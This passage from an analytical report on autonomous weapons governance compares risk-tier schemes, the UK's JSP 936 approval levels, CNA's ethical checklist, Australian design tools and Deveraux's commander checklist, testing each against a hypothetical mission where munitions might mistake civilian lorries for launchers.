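The requirements are the least developed part of both schemes. Panwar says someone still has to work out the measures for each level, and Shanahan doesn't specify how much stricter the safeguards for a high-risk weapon should be. Neither gives a maximum error rate. An engineer who learns that a munition is high-risk therefore knows that it needs more scrutiny, but not how much.

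Panwar and Shanahan disagree most about weapons that seek out people. Panwar would ban fully autonomous ones, partly because of the rule of distinction, although he concedes that the moral argument looks weak given that armies design weapons to kill people anyway. Shanahan reserves his top level for weapons that an overwhelming number of states and militaries reject, and he would normally permit other lethal weapons. If the brigade's munitions targeted soldiers on foot, Panwar would forbid them and Shanahan would probably call them high-risk.

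Shanahan also considers whether a weapon's effects are reversible, how predictable the weapon is, and the context, including urgency and the consequences of not using it. Urgency and the consequences of not using the weapon are reasons to accept a risk, but they don't reduce it. A lorry driver is in the same danger whether or not the brigade urgently needs to destroy the launchers, so an assessor who lowered the rating because of urgency would understate the danger.

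### What moves a weapon between tiers

Panwar counts a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous, because a supervisor may struggle to intervene in a fast and unpredictable battle. This stops an army from lowering a weapon's rating by adding a supervisor who can do little. But the brigade's munitions would then be high-risk with or without jamming, even though a working radio link might let someone stop a strike on a lorry.

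A software change can alter a weapon's risk level without any visible sign. According to a UN report, the Turkish Kargu-2 drone autonomously hunted fighters in Libya in 2020. Panwar rates it high-risk. Other reports, since disputed, claimed that it could recognise faces and hunt particular people, which would have put it in his "unacceptable" level. He acknowledges that only a weapon's developer or user would know its real level, since software can easily switch it between modes. Other states could not rely on the rating unless they had some way to inspect the weapon.

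Panwar applied the model to more than 25 existing weapons and seven generic ones, and published ten of the results. In these, he places the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an American drone, at the high level and an Israeli swarm used against Hamas at the medium level. He gives the two weapons identical values for all five properties, but they end up on different levels because he classes the Valkyrie as a swarm and the Israeli weapon as the sensors and shooters of a network.

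Panwar cautions that he may have assessed some values incorrectly, but the inconsistency still shows that the five properties do not determine a weapon's level. A military that wanted a lower rating could look for a class that gives it one.

### Approval levels in the United Kingdom

The British armed forces have an official scheme, which ranks the ethical risk of each use of AI and assigns someone to approve it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, covers everything from weapons to personnel software. Assessors consider the likelihood and impact of the risks together and choose one of five ratings:

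- **Minor or moderate:** the part of the ministry responsible for the project, such as the Army, oversees approval and may delegate it.
- **Major:** a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee, must approve.
- **Severe or critical:** the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, must approve, or ministers in exceptional cases.

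For risks rated major or higher, project teams should also record why they chose AI over existing technology. The directive calls for special attention to AI that contributes to physical force, but does not give it a fixed rating. It also has no list of forbidden weapons, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. If the ethical risks are unacceptable, such as when severe harm is already occurring, the ministry must halt development or use until it can manage them.

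Assessors rate the residual risk, assuming that the safeguards are in place and working as intended. This has an advantage over Panwar's scheme, because a project team can get a lower rating by making the system safer. But the rating also determines who approves the project, so a team that overestimates its safeguards may avoid review by the senior officials best placed to challenge the estimate.

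Jamming makes this problem worse. Suppose the munitions' developers rated the residual risk as moderate because they expected operators to call the munitions back if civilian traffic increased. Once jamming cuts the link, the rating is wrong because operators can no longer do so. The directive requires a new assessment when material changes affect the overall risk, but somebody has to recognise that losing the link is such a change.

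Outsiders cannot check where the ministry draws the line between ratings. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards made with the ministry's research laboratory, says the assessment toolkit is in the second part of JSP 936, which is not available to the public. One card, *The UK's AI Principles*, gives sample questions about how a system might fail, who would suffer and what would happen if it were not used. These questions help an assessor describe a risk, but they do not help the assessor rank it.

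The UK Ministry of Defence is also still learning to use the scheme. Its progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), describes implementation as being at a "formative stage" and a shortage of qualified staff as the most significant challenge. The ministry's main branches have each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI and handle risks at the lowest appropriate level. This keeps routine projects moving, but it leaves much of the risk ranking to organisations that are short of experts.

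A rating can also go out of date. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that a model that tested well may fail six months into operational use as conditions change. JSP 936 requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", which leaves each project to decide how often to monitor.

### A rating for each mission

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues (2025), in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose rating a specific weapon in a specific setting. They adapt a framework that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for climate risks. It divides risk into four parts, which the test mission can illustrate:

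- **Hazard** is the source of harm, including the munition's warhead, its endurance and its tendency to mistake lorries for launchers.
- **Exposure** is who and what the hazard can reach, such as the 400 lorries and their drivers.
- **Vulnerability** is whatever makes them easier to harm. The drivers may not know about the munitions, or may have no other road to use.
- **Response** is whatever reduces the harm, such as a timer that disarms the munition after three hours.

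Risk factors can make one another worse. For example, a long flight is more dangerous if jamming also prevents anyone from deactivating the munition. Blanchard and colleagues add risks from outside the weapon, such as political pressure to use it before testing is complete. They also count the risks of regulation, because strict rules could block a weapon that would have spared civilians.

Assessors then place each possible harm in a matrix. Blanchard and colleagues offer the matrix below as an illustration and say it needs refinement.

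| Severity | Likelihood 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

If the munitions make one mistake in 10,000 looks, the 33 per cent chance of a mistaken strike makes the test mission high-risk, whether a driver's death counts as major or serious. With one mistake in 100,000 looks, the 4 per cent chance makes the risk low or negligible. The severity labels have no definitions, so assessors could call a driver's death "serious" and then rate a 19 per cent chance of it as a negligible risk.

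Blanchard and colleagues say that likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response, but in the test mission it also depends heavily on exposure. With 20 lorries in the area instead of 400, the rating of the less accurate munitions would fall from high to low or negligible. An assessor who considered traffic only when judging severity would miss this effect.

The most useful addition to the matrix is a rating of the evidence behind each estimate as strong, medium or weak. A likelihood below 20 per cent based on weak evidence can then count the same as one of 20 to 40 per cent based on strong evidence. The more accurate munition would therefore be high-risk if its error rate came only from trials on empty roads.

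### Whose tolerance for risk

Blanchard and colleagues argue that how much risk is acceptable depends on the values and aims of the community concerned, and on how important the weapon is to that community. A matrix cannot determine this. For international rules, they take the relevant community to be the international community, because armies use these weapons across borders and many groups have a stake in them. They want armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations, among others, to settle the limits by deliberating in a forum widely seen as legitimate. The possible results range from a complete ban to voluntary codes of conduct.

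The case for such a forum is strong, because nobody represents the lorry drivers if the brigade's own army sets the limit. Blanchard and colleagues also want assessments to consider groups who may face greater danger, including disabled people, women and girls, and people in the Global South.

They acknowledge that defining a global community is much harder than defining a national one. A government can claim to represent its citizens when it sets a limit for dangerous factories, but no institution has the same claim to represent everyone an autonomous weapon might endanger. Neither the CCW nor the General Assembly gives the drivers a vote, and their government might be at war with the brigade's.

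Blanchard and colleagues suggest inferring shared values from humanitarian law and from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how it is right to fight. To balance these values against military interests, they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × A) / (C × B)

Here I is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as distinction, and A is the value the community places on that principle in general. C is how important the weapon is to a competing interest in the case at hand, such as national security, and B is the general value of that interest. A higher result means a stronger reason to protect the principle.

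People using the formula must state what they are giving up, but the law forbids some trade-offs. A commander may not launch an indiscriminate attack, however valuable the target. A forum could use the formula to choose among lawful options, such as how much testing to require, but not to excuse a weapon that cannot distinguish lorries from launchers.

### The test mission under each scheme

| Scheme | What it rates | Rating of the test mission | What would change the rating |
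|---|---|---|---|
| Panwar | A type of weapon | High, because the munitions are fully autonomous and offensive | Medium if an operator chose each target; unacceptable if the munitions sought out soldiers or kept learning in flight |
| Shanahan | A type of weapon, with some attention to context | Probably high | Excessive, possibly, if the munitions kept learning in flight |
| JSP 936 | A use of AI, after safeguards | Uncertain, because the detailed criteria are not public, but the use of force calls for special attention | Better safeguards, or the loss of one the assessors relied on |
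| Blanchard and colleagues | A weapon in a particular setting | High with one mistake in 10,000 looks | Low or negligible with 20 lorries, or with one mistake in 100,000 looks, if the evidence is strong |

If the brigade sent the same munitions over an empty desert, Blanchard and colleagues' rating would fall sharply, but Panwar's would stay high. The two ratings suit different decisions. A defence ministry deciding how thoroughly to test a new munition needs a rating for the type of weapon, because it doesn't know every place where the munition will fly. The brigade knows the place and the time, so it needs a rating for the mission. Officers could misjudge the risk if they use one rating in place of the other, for instance by treating a "medium" weapon as a medium risk on any road.

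Requiring an operator to choose each target would lower Panwar's rating from high to medium. But if the operator approved every target the software suggested, the drivers would be in almost as much danger as before. Blanchard and colleagues' rating would fall only if the operator prevented mistakes.

Rating each function separately can also understate the risk of some functions. In a networked weapon, Panwar rates the part that decides to strike as high-risk but the sensors and launchers as medium. Suppose the brigade used one drone to identify launchers and a computer on the ground to order the strikes. The mistake that kills a lorry driver would probably begin in the drone's recognition software, which is in the lower tier. Panwar thinks rigorous testing would be enough for that software, but the testing would have to match the seriousness of the harm its errors could cause, whatever its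 tier.

### Combining ratings without false precision

The ratings in these schemes are ordinal, meaning they rank risks but do not measure the differences between them. "High" is worse than "medium", but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, or that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high. The result of adding or multiplying such ratings therefore depends on the numbers people choose for each one.

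The numbers assigned to low, medium and high ratings can reverse the result of Alexy's formula. Suppose a forum rates the munitions' interference with distinction as low and the general value of distinction as high. It rates both the importance of destroying the launchers and the general value of national security as medium. If low, medium and high are 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives 3 divided by 4, or 0.75, which favours using the munitions. Blanchard and colleagues mention 0, 2, 4 and 16 as possible values. If low, medium and high are 2, 4 and 16, the same ratings give 32 divided by 16, or 2, which favours protecting the civilians. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign values themselves, partly because people could see them as arbitrary.

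Assessors can combine ordinal ratings safely if they use only their order. They can let the worst rating decide, much as a system must pass all of Browne and Bailey's gates. Or they can write explicit rules for each combination, as Panwar largely does. Such rules still contain value judgements, but other people can read them and object. They also discard information. For example, if the worst rating decides, a munition with one serious weakness gets the same result as one with five.

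Even a matrix that starts from real probabilities can mislead. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, chances of 1 per cent and 19 per cent get the same rating, but 21 per cent gets a different one. They also do not specify whether the likelihood refers to one mission or a whole campaign. With the more accurate munitions, a single mission is low-risk or negligible, but ten missions together have about a 33 per cent chance of at least one mistaken strike, which is high. A brigade that assessed its missions one at a time would miss the higher rating.

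Blanchard and colleagues discuss replacing the boxes with continuous scales and showing uncertainty as a band. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) supports a similar approach for British military aircraft. It warns that the safety risks of AI may be difficult to quantify and says that safety cases (the documents that argue a system is safe enough) should include the uncertainty in any figures.

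For the test mission, an assessor might estimate that the munitions make between one mistake in 100,000 looks and one in 10,000, so the chance of a mistaken strike is between 4 and 33 per cent. That range covers ratings from low or negligible to high. If the assessor reports only one rating, the commander will not learn that it depends on an error rate nobody has measured on busy roads.

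## Checklists of ethical and legal risks

A commander learns from a risk tier roughly how dangerous a munition is, but not what might go wrong with it. A checklist can supply that detail. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study from the research centre CNA, which advises the US Navy, lists 565 questions about the legal and ethical risks of autonomous systems. Buyers could write them into contracts, and commanders could go through them before an operation. Australian defence researchers instead drew up three documents for developers to fill in while designing a system.

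Both groups wanted to replace vague ethical principles with things somebody can check. This works well for equipment and records, but less well for the questions that matter most in the test mission, because their answers also depend on judgement.

### How CNA compiled the questions

Two Navy offices wanted to know which decisions people must make themselves and which they could transfer to an "intelligent autonomous system". The term covers weapons and also software that might, for example, wrongly deny a sailor's pay.

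Stumborg and colleagues read almost 200 documents rather than asking a group of experts to list their concerns. The documents included papers by campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, military targeting manuals, and AI strategies from governments with very different views on civil rights. They also read about self-driving cars, parole decisions and facial recognition. They included facial recognition because it has already caused harm and because it resembles targeting, since software picks somebody out of a crowd for further action.

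This produced 4,641 concerns. The team removed duplicates, concerns that autonomy does not create, concerns that were neither legal nor ethical, and any that nobody could measure, test or act on. They worded the remaining 565 as questions and sorted them into 13 groups called dimensions.

| Dimension | Main question, in short |
|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Does everyone use the same terms? |
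| Continuity of legal accountability | Is someone who understands the risks accountable at every moment? |
| Degree of autonomy | Can people adjust the autonomy as their tolerance for risk changes? |
| Necessity of autonomy | Does the advantage over a non-autonomous system justify the risk? |
| Command and control | Has the commander done everything practicable to keep control, and to make the system fail safely without it? |
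| Presence of protected persons and objects | Will there be people or things that the system must not harm? |
| Pre-operational audit logs | Did the developers keep control of the data, software and hardware? |
| Operational audit logs | Will there be a record of what the system sensed and did? |
| Human-machine teaming | Does the design make use of people's better judgement? |
| Test and evaluation adequacy | Did the tests reflect the complexity of the real environment? |
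| Autonomy training and education | Do developers, leaders and operators know enough to avoid misuse? |
| Mission duration and geographic extent | Could conditions change enough during the mission to raise the risk? |
| Civil and natural rights | Have developers removed biases that would treat people unfairly? |

Experts from the Department of Defense commented on the draft. Some objected to questions that conflicted with their organisation's position, but the team kept the questions because the list was meant to include the concerns of people who disagree.

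Stumborg and colleagues decided not to rank the questions. They argue that a question's importance depends on the mission, and that how often a concern appears in the literature is a poor guide to its importance. For instance, only two of the documents mentioned whether a weapon can recognise surrender. This is a fair argument against a universal ranking, but without one, each user has to work out which questions are critical.

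### From a question to a contract

CNA (2021) presents the questions as a way to turn ethical principles into "measurable and testable contractual obligations". The Pentagon's purchasing rules already provide for such obligations through key performance parameters, which are essential attributes that testers must be able to measure. Stumborg and colleagues want every autonomous system to have a key performance parameter covering the features that make ethical use possible.

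A programme manager would discard the checklist questions that don't apply and divide the rest into mandatory requirements and ones that would be nice to have. If the system fails a mandatory requirement, the manager must find more money, relax the requirement and accept the risk, or halt the programme. The government generally doesn't pay a supplier that fails to meet a contract requirement, so a contract has more force than a policy statement.

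The same method could give vague words a definite meaning. One of the Pentagon's AI principles is that systems should be "traceable". Stumborg and colleagues suggest that a system could count as traceable if engineers can answer yes to all 53 questions about pre-operational records, such as whether there is a written policy on keeping training data. They admit that a few of these questions still contain subjective words.

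The buyer can turn a question into a contract requirement mostly by rewording it. For example, the question of whether the system can recognise symbols that protect people and objects, such as a red cross, becomes a statement that the system "shall" recognise them. Testers could fly the brigade's munitions past marked ambulances and count the failures, but the contract would also have to specify an acceptable failure rate, the distance and the weather. Before the mission, the commander would need to know whether the munition's sensors can detect the symbol at all, since a sensor that measures only heat will probably miss a painted cross.

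Another question is whether the accountable person can disable, redirect or recall the system if it seems to be breaking the law or the rules of engagement. This is easy to test as a contract requirement, and the munitions might pass on a range with a working radio link. On the test mission, the person cannot do any of these things because of the jamming.

Turning a checklist question into a requirement by replacing "can" with "shall" can introduce the risk that the question is meant to identify. For example, one question is whether the system can attack, without an operator's approval, a target that is not on any preplanned list. "Yes" is the worrying answer, but the reworded version would require the supplier to build that behaviour. The buyer has to decide whether to forbid it, and forbidding it would rule out the brigade's munitions, which are supposed to find launchers that nobody has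 located.

Some questions cannot become contract requirements. For example, a supplier cannot promise that autonomous weapons will be the brigade's only way to destroy the launchers, because that depends on what other weapons the brigade has on the day.

### The commander's use of the list

Stumborg and colleagues expect the commander's military lawyer to do most of the work before an operation. With help from technical and operational staff, the lawyer would choose the relevant questions, ideally long in advance, and build the results into the rules of engagement. Any risk the programme manager left in place passes to the commander, who must reduce it, accept it or not use the system.

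One example is a system that is supposed to report its own malfunctions to an operator. The commander would have to deal with the risk of an unknown malfunction only if the enemy, the weather or something else could interrupt communications. In the test mission, the brigade could shorten the flight so that a faulty munition has less time to do damage.

This approach treats every unsatisfactory answer as a risk that a commander might accept, which is reasonable for a malfunction report but not for a legal prohibition. Stumborg and colleagues found no agreed boundary between legal and ethical concerns, and they do not separate the questions that way. A commander using the list could therefore accept the risk that the munitions cannot tell lorries from launchers, although no officer has the legal authority to do so. The lawyer would have to mark such questions beforehand.

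The study is also neutral in the dispute over human judgement and human control. It includes questions from both sides, so being unable to recall the munitions counts as one risk among many, whereas Boulanin and colleagues would rule out the mission for that reason.

### Australia's three tools

The Australian method came out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra attended by 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants posted claims online about what military AI should or should not do, with evidence for and against them. In *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) grouped the results under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The organisers then developed three tools.

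| Tool | What it covers | Who completes it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The military setting, the decisions that the AI supports, its work with operators, safeguards against misuse, the ethical framework, expert advice and testing methods | Developers, starting early in the design |
| Risk matrix | For each project activity, the ethical issue, the risk if nobody addresses it, the planned action, the timeline and the person responsible | Developers, throughout the project |
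| Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan | How the contractor will meet the government's legal and ethical requirements | The contractor, for programmes above a certain level of ethical risk, in time to inform the weapons review |

The tools are much shorter than CNA's list and are used earlier. In a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Cooper, Copeland and Sanders point out that much of the design happens before a military begins to buy a system, often among people who may not know that a weapons review is required. The tools would make them consider the law while they can still change the design. The defence department could also require in the contract that a new weapon be able to pass the review.

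However, the developers assess themselves, which Cooper and colleagues acknowledge has inherent risks and does not remove the need for independent testing. The risk matrix has another weakness when applied to weapons, because developers estimate the risk to the project's objectives. Under a literal reading, a danger to lorry drivers would count only if it threatened the project.

Cooper and colleagues distinguish between rules that require a measurable result and rules that require a process. CNA's contract requirements are mostly meant to set measurable results, while the Australian tools mostly set out a process. A supplier could complete all three Australian documents conscientiously and still deliver a munition that confuses lorries with launchers, although the documents should at least name the person responsible for dealing with the problem. A contract that requires measurable results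 could catch the fault, but only if the buyer had included lorries in the requirements.

The Australian tools also give the brigade little help on the day of the mission. Developers describe the setting where they expect the munition to be used, and nobody has to update that description when a commander chooses a busier road. CNA's list at least includes questions for the commander's staff to answer.

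The Australian Department of Defence (2021) published the workshop's findings to support possible policy, but had not officially endorsed the method when Cooper and colleagues wrote their chapter in 2023. There is some evidence of practical work since 2021. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) presents a case study of Athena AI, a system built by an industry-led project with government funding. The case study is not an independent trial, because Bornstein works for the company and Devitt, who led the original method, is also an author. Another report from the Defence Science and Technology Group is partly for people who want to apply or revise the method, but its seven risk scenarios are hypothetical. CNA tested its list by asking experts to comment on it, which is a good way to find missing questions but does not show how well a busy headquarters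 could use the list.

### The questions that matter most for the test mission

The table applies five of CNA's questions, shortened here, to the brigade's munitions.

| Question | What the army can measure | What needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system distinguish military from civilian objects at least as well as a non-autonomous alternative? | Errors by both systems among the same launchers and lorries | Which alternative makes a fair comparison |
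| Can the system detect an object unlike anything in its training data? | How often it holds fire when shown unfamiliar types of lorry | How often is enough |
| Did the tests reflect the complexity of the real environment? | Differences in terrain, traffic and jamming between the trials and the mission area | Whether those differences matter |
| Could conditions change enough during the mission to raise the risk? | Changes in traffic over previous three-hour periods | Whether the fighting will put more civilians on the roads |
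| Does the military advantage justify the risk? | The likely number of launchers destroyed and lorries hit | Whether the first is worth the second |

The first question is the most useful because it requires the munition to do at least as well as the alternative, so the army doesn't need to invent an acceptable error rate. But passing would not make the attack lawful, and the result depends heavily on the alternative. Even a munition with a high error rate could pass if the alternative is artillery fire at places where launchers might be hiding, and a fairly good one could fail if the alternative is a pilot who can take a second look.

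Other questions require judgement even though they look measurable, such as whether the system can tell if a target is valuable enough to risk collateral damage. Engineers can test whether a munition stays within a limit the commander set before launch, but not whether that limit was right.

### Coverage and box-ticking

A long list helps mainly by reminding people of things they might otherwise forget. CNA's questions include points that neither an error rate nor a risk tier covers, such as whether the accountable people know the current rules of engagement, who answers for a friendly-fire incident, and whether a system trained by one country might work differently when an ally uses it.

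Answering every question on the list would take about 19 hours at two minutes each. Stumborg and colleagues agree that nobody could use the whole list every time, so they expect people to select the questions they need. But an officer preparing an urgent attack may not know which questions are safe to drop. The list also has near-duplicates, including two questions about whether a non-autonomous system could do the job.

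Stumborg and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon maintain an official list, update it every quarter and publish as much of it as possible. Planners could then prepare short versions in advance for particular kinds of mission. This would help, provided that they also decided then which answers should stop a mission. Otherwise, a high score could hide a serious risk. If the brigade's lawyer selects 50 questions and can answer 49 satisfactorily, the score is 98 per cent, even if the remaining question is whether the munition can distinguish a lorry from a launcher.

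Contracts can encourage box-ticking too, because a supplier gets paid for meeting the wording. Stumborg and colleagues propose requiring the "presence" of features that enable ethical use, because they argue that only people can act ethically. But a munition with a recall function has that feature even when jamming makes it useless. The contract would need to require that the function work under jamming, or that the munition disarm itself if jamming blocks the recall signal.

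A "yes" on a checklist is more credible if somebody has to attach the test result or document behind it and someone outside the project checks it. *From AI ethics principles to practices* proposes an independent ethics board that would turn principles into specific requirements for each stage of a system's life and set criteria for balancing principles that conflict. Such a board could insist on trials among civilian lorries before the army bought the munitions, but the brigade would still have to check whether the roads in its area resembled the ones in the trials.

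## A commander's checklist for launching an autonomous weapon

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) proposes a three-item checklist as part of a wider set of rules on when US commanders may launch autonomous weapons. Brennan Deveraux is an army major and strategist at the US Army War College, and the views are his own. His checklist is short enough for an officer preparing an urgent attack, who would have little use for 565 questions. But a brigade could complete it without finding out how often its munitions mistake lorries for launchers.

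### From approving weapons to using them

Deveraux complains that US policy explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved but gives commanders little help in deciding when to launch it. He points out that the directive's requirement for "appropriate care" and compliance with the law could apply to any weapon, and that the word "appropriate" appears in it nearly two dozen times. He wants the Department of War to spell out what people must do before a launch, and to accept that those who do it have exercised enough judgement.

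His rules rest on four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

The department would certify operators, who would earn a formal qualification through coursework and assessed missions in a simulator. It would put one organisation, such as the Army's Fires Center of Excellence, in charge of training and doctrine. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) instead proposes certifying the weapon. An army needs both, because a qualified operator cannot make up for a munition that nobody tested among lorries, and test results are of little use if the operator cannot interpret them.

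Accountability mostly concerns what happens after a mistake. Deveraux considers accidents inevitable. Under his proposal, units would have to report them, and investigators with technical expertise would examine the whole mission, including the choice of munition. He suggests recording mishaps in a database like the one for military aviation. He doesn't think the army must dismiss a commander every time a weapon hits the wrong target.

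### Who may authorise a launch

Release authority is the power to order the use of a particular weapon. Deveraux wants it to vary with the theatre of war and the type of weapon, as it already does for the Army's long-range missiles and for mines that soldiers scatter from a distance. A division or a joint task force, which combines several services, might hold release authority for the most controversial autonomous weapons, those that operate deep in enemy territory. A brigade or even a battalion could launch less controversial ones.

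He warns against reserving the decision for the secretary of war or a combatant commander, the officer in charge of US forces across a whole region. He thinks such a rule, though easy to write, would turn "a tactical tool into a strategic weapon" that armies would rarely use. In the test mission, a mobile launcher may have moved before officials in Washington answer a request. The brigade's staff probably also know the local roads better than officers at a distant headquarters do.

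On the other hand, the brigade badly wants the launchers destroyed. A more senior officer has less at stake in any one attack and may see consequences that the brigade misses. The British directive on military AI addresses this by sending decisions about riskier uses to more senior people. Deveraux's scale depends on how controversial a weapon is, but he does not explain how to measure that. Expected harm to civilians would be a better basis for the scale. The brigade could then launch its munitions over an empty desert on its own authority, but would need the division's consent to send them over busy roads.

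### The checklist

The checklist comes under restrictions. Staff planning an autonomous attack would have to do three things:

1. Set the weapon's flight path, the area where it may attack, and how long it may operate without contact with a person.
2. Narrow the permitted targets to suit the weapon and the phase of the operation. Staffs already do something similar for artillery, using a matrix that gives instructions for each phase and munition.
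3. State in the unit's orders what tactical conditions justify using the weapon, such as poor communications, a lack of air support or an emergency.

Deveraux calls these items a starting point. The limits on area, time and targets resemble the factors in Cook's test of human control. But Deveraux only requires the planner to fill in the limits, while Cook requires a reviewer to judge whether a long flight or a crowded area is acceptable given how well the weapon discriminates.

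### Mission limits or general bans

Deveraux also considers some general bans. The department could forbid autonomous attacks on people, or on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. It could go further and allow only targets that are easy to distinguish, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, but he thinks this would make the weapons much less useful. He would rather forbid a few specific actions and let commanders set the other limits for each mission.

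His main reason is that the risk depends on the circumstances. He cites a paper the United States submitted to the CCW talks in 2018, which describes a hypothetical weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. If the whole complex is a military objective, using the weapon there is much like firing artillery at it. The same weapon would be far more dangerous in a town.

This is a good argument for setting the area and the time mission by mission, because nobody could choose sensible values for every mission in advance. It is less persuasive for the type of target. A general rule, such as the ICRC's proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature, still protects civilians when a commander is tired, rushed or too optimistic, and other governments can know what it forbids. Deveraux himself accepts that restrictions may have to be tight at first, especially for the Army, because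 morally ambiguous situations are most likely on land.

### Hunting critical targets

Deveraux applies his framework to three types of mission: hunting critical targets, protecting forces and denying terrain to an enemy. His critical-target scenario is the closest to the test mission.

A headquarters wants to strike the enemy's long-range rocket launchers and command posts all at once, but the targets are widely dispersed, and it has too few reconnaissance and strike aircraft to cover every place they might be. It therefore covers some areas with the forces it controls directly and sends autonomous munitions to others, including areas deep in enemy territory where communications are poor. The munitions search for the distinctive features of a rocket pod, or for tents that emit strong electromagnetic signals.

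Certified planners confine the munitions to areas where they suspect the enemy is hiding, and can also limit the hunt to the periods when friendly aircraft are most vulnerable. Standing orders or the rules of engagement specify who may set up these hunting areas. A munition that finds nothing destroys itself or flies back. The headquarters tracks the munitions and reports any that behave irregularly.

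The scenario includes all four pillars, but accountability is weak. Deveraux concedes that many of the strikes would probably go unobserved and that the headquarters might struggle to assess the damage promptly. If a munition hit a civilian lorry, investigators might never learn of it.

He also assumes large advances in targeting technology and expects the first such weapons to stay far from friendly forces and civilians. This helps explain why the checklist has no item on civilian traffic.

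The United States once developed a weapon for a very similar job. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, describes it in a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). After the 1991 Gulf War, engineers designed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System to find ballistic missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could search about 160 square km. Its tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders worried that it would attack the wrong targets, especially if it searched a larger area or flew longer. The test mission's area is two and a half times as large as the area this weapon could search. A data link could have let operators intervene, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

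Deveraux argues that AI and mass-produced drones have since made such weapons worthwhile. Cheap drones do make it less wasteful to launch munitions that find no target. But a low price doesn't help a munition tell a launcher from a lorry, so the old worry remains until someone shows that the recognition software has improved enough.

One of his terrain-denial scenarios shows how a planner can set a target limit that does little to protect civilians. Munitions monitor a main supply route that enemy forces must use, and may attack if they detect three or more vehicles or a bulk fuel carrier. Three civilian lorries driving together would meet that condition. Another version, which limits attacks to armoured or tracked vehicles, would be much safer, but either limit would satisfy the second item on the checklist.

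### The checklist on the test mission

The table applies the whole framework to the brigade's munitions.

| Part of the framework | What the brigade could enter | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Qualified planners and operators | Whether their training covered lorries that resemble launchers |
| Release authority | Probably the division, since nobody can recall the munitions and civilians are nearby | How controversial a weapon must be to need the division's consent |
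| Area and time | 20 by 20 km, for three hours without human contact | How large an area and how long a flight would be too much |
| Targets | Mobile air-defence launchers only | Whether the munitions can recognise them among 400 lorries |
| Justification | Jamming, and the threat to friendly aircraft | Whether another weapon could do the job more safely |
| Accountability | A duty to report and investigate mistaken strikes | How the brigade would find out about one |

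Deveraux's possible general restrictions conflict here. He names air-defence systems as easily distinguishable targets, but a launcher on a lorry chassis is also a wheeled military vehicle that a munition could confuse with a civilian one. Whether the restrictions allow an attack on the launcher probably depends on the munition's sensor. Deveraux notes that air-defence radars have unique signatures, so a munition that homes in on them is unlikely to strike a civilian lorry. The brigade's munitions detect the launcher itself, so the ban on confusable vehicles might well rule them out.

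Jamming counts in favour of the launch on Deveraux's checklist, because poor communications are one of the conditions that can justify an autonomous weapon. Boulanin and colleagues, however, treat the loss of supervision as a reason not to launch among civilians. Jamming explains why the brigade needs autonomy, but it also makes a mistake harder to stop. A planner who cites jamming as a justification should also have to record that danger.

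The brigade could still use the checklist to find a safer plan. Suppose friendly aircraft need to cross the area during one half-hour, and the planners limit the hunt to that period. If the munitions encounter lorries at a steady rate, the number of looks falls from 4,000 to about 670. At an error rate of one in 10,000 looks, the chance of at least one mistaken strike drops from about 33 to 6 per cent. The shorter hunt would also make finding a launcher less likely.

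The planners could not make this calculation from the checklist alone, because no item requires an error rate. Deveraux seems to leave that to earlier stages, since he thinks an army is unlikely to field or use a weapon that cannot identify its targets well enough. But approval based on trials in open country is poor evidence that a weapon will identify targets well on busy roads. He also writes that a preplanned attack in an area with possible civilian casualties demands a high level of certainty, and the test mission is such an attack. A fourth item could require the staff to state how many mistaken strikes they expect and the evidence for that estimate.

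### Whether authorising a launch counts as control

Deveraux mainly argues that people always control autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. He considers it misleading to say that anyone is "out of the loop", because that depends on where one draws the loop. He wants the department to define the loop broadly enough that no weapon could count as outside human control.

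He therefore treats supervision after launch as optional. In his protection scenario, a soldier with a tablet watches over a swarm of drones that defends a unit from enemy aircraft. If the unit comes under attack, the commander can let the soldier stop watching and join the fight, provided planners decided beforehand when this would be acceptable.

Other writers support parts of this view. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control*, which does not represent the organisation's policy, points out that people wrote the software that guides the weapon. A commander who uses it chooses to rely on an earlier human decision instead of making a new one during the attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, places human judgement in the decision to authorise force and launch the weapon, even if nobody can overrule it afterwards.

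Work's CNAS paper adds a practical argument against requiring a person to approve each strike. One American bomb releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds, so approving every strike would take 40 operators. Work fears that a blanket rule would push commanders towards unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

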